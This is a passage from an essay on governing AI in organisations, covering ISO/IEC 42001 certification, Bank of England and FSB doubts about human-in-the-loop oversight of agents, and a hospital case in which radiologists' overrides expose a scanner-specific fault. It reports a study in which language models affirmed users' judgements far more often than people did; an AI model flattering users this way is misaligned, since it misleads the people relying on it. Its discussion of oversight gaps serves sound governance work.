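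Only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate. An outside auditor examines a sample of records and interviews staff to see whether the management system meets the standard before awarding one. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certificate is reasonable evidence that the organisation has assigned roles, assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds.

A certificate does not show that a tool is accurate or that reviewers catch its errors. A hospital could follow its certified procedure and still miss the fault on the new scanner if the procedure required only a yearly check of overall accuracy. The Delaware law firm that filed false statements of law had an AI subcommittee, chaired by the lawyer who signed the brief. An organisation also chooses which activities its certificate covers, so a buyer should read that scope and ask for the "statement of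 applicability", which lists the controls in the standard that the organisation adopted or left out, and explains why.

### Financial regulators on the human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to doubt that a human in the loop can control AI agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". She was discussing agents that trade in financial markets or pay for a customer's shopping. She said the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed. For trading, she raised the possibility of a market-wide kill switch. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years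 that existing frameworks were sufficient.

Firms had told the Bank much the same at the roundtables, where participants said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. Members of an advisory group made a similar point in February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). These firms would save money if regulators required less human review, but Breeden's argument about speed and scale doesn't depend on what they said.

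In its draft, the FSB lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions. It describes real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions as impractical once a firm uses many agents, and accepts that machines may do most of the monitoring, but maintains that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability". Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported the same emphasis from executives of both institutions in May. The FSB published its final report on 16 October, again with 12 sound practices, as Lai (2026) notes in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. Firms can choose among the practices, which are not binding.

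A senior manager with overall accountability has a reason to pay for good controls, which a clerk who approves payments cannot do. But her accountability doesn't stop a wrong payment, and without usable information about the agents, she is in much the same position as the reviewer who signs without evidence. Breeden's doubts concern agents' actions, and they don't remove a lender's legal duties when it refuses someone a loan.

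In a response to the FSB's consultation, Shankar pointed out that in several of the draft's examples, a person steps in only when the AI signals a problem, such as a low confidence score or a customer who sounds frustrated. If the AI is wrong but confident, nobody checks its output. The draft recommends independent staff, but they also need information that does not come from the system they oversee, such as a random sample of its decisions or customers' complaints.

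### The people around the system

Committees and reporting lines do not guarantee that people talk to one another. In *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026), Isabella Banks argues that the quality of oversight depends more on human relationships than on how a reviewer interacts with her screen. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that expertise in fields such as radiology and policing arises from dealings with other people and doesn't simply belong to the individual professional. If so, a reviewer's ability to oversee an AI also depends on the people she works with.

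Banks considers how professionals who use an AI relate to each other, to its developers, and to the people their decisions affect. She expects AI to weaken the relationships among professionals. A precise risk score or a well-written answer looks certain, so a professional may stop asking colleagues for a second opinion. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. She worries that professionals who get used to being affirmed will tolerate less criticism from colleagues.

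Developers often know little about the workplace. Banks thinks that they should study how professionals work as well as interview them, and that professionals can help choose data and design the monitoring. A developer who spent a day in a hospital's emergency department might learn that the hospital was about to replace a scanner.

Her essay is theoretical, and she does not measure whether closer relationships reduce errors. But she does identify relationships as something an organisation chart leaves out. The hospital could act on this with little effort by holding a weekly half-hour meeting for radiologists to discuss the scans on which they disagreed with the tool, and by arranging a named contact at the provider.

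### One override, from the desk to a new version

On 3 March, the radiologist finds the late bleed and corrects the report. The software prompts her for the reason she disagreed with the tool, and she clicks "missed bleed". Her correction could already get lost here. If the software stored only the final report, nobody could later tell that she had overruled the AI. If it required a long form, she might skip it because twelve scans are still waiting.

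She finds another missed bleed two weeks later and mentions it at the weekly meeting. Two colleagues have each had one too, all on the new scanner. Without the meeting, each of them might have taken it for bad luck.

The risk function counts the overrides every week. Its log records the scanner used, so the missed bleeds are not hidden in a hospital-wide average. On 26 March, the count for the new scanner reaches five and the owner receives an alert. She has promised the board shorter waiting times and would like to see another month of data, but she suspends the tool for that scanner because the head of risk can overrule her after a day.

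The owner sends the scans to the provider. A support team might reply, correctly, that the tool still meets its advertised accuracy on average, and close the case. The hospital's contract should therefore require the provider to investigate missed bleeds by a fixed date and to tell other customers with the same scanner. In this case, the provider finds the cause and supplies a new version in May.

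The hospital then runs the new version silently on older scans, including the five the tool missed. Passing those five proves little, because the provider may have used them to train it. The test also needs bleeds the provider has never seen, and scans from the other scanners in case the repair has made the tool worse on those. The owner and the head of risk sign off, and the tool returns to the new scanner in June.

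Someone should also tell the radiologist what her reports led to. If she hears nothing, she may stop clicking the button, and the hospital will find out about the next fault later than it could have.
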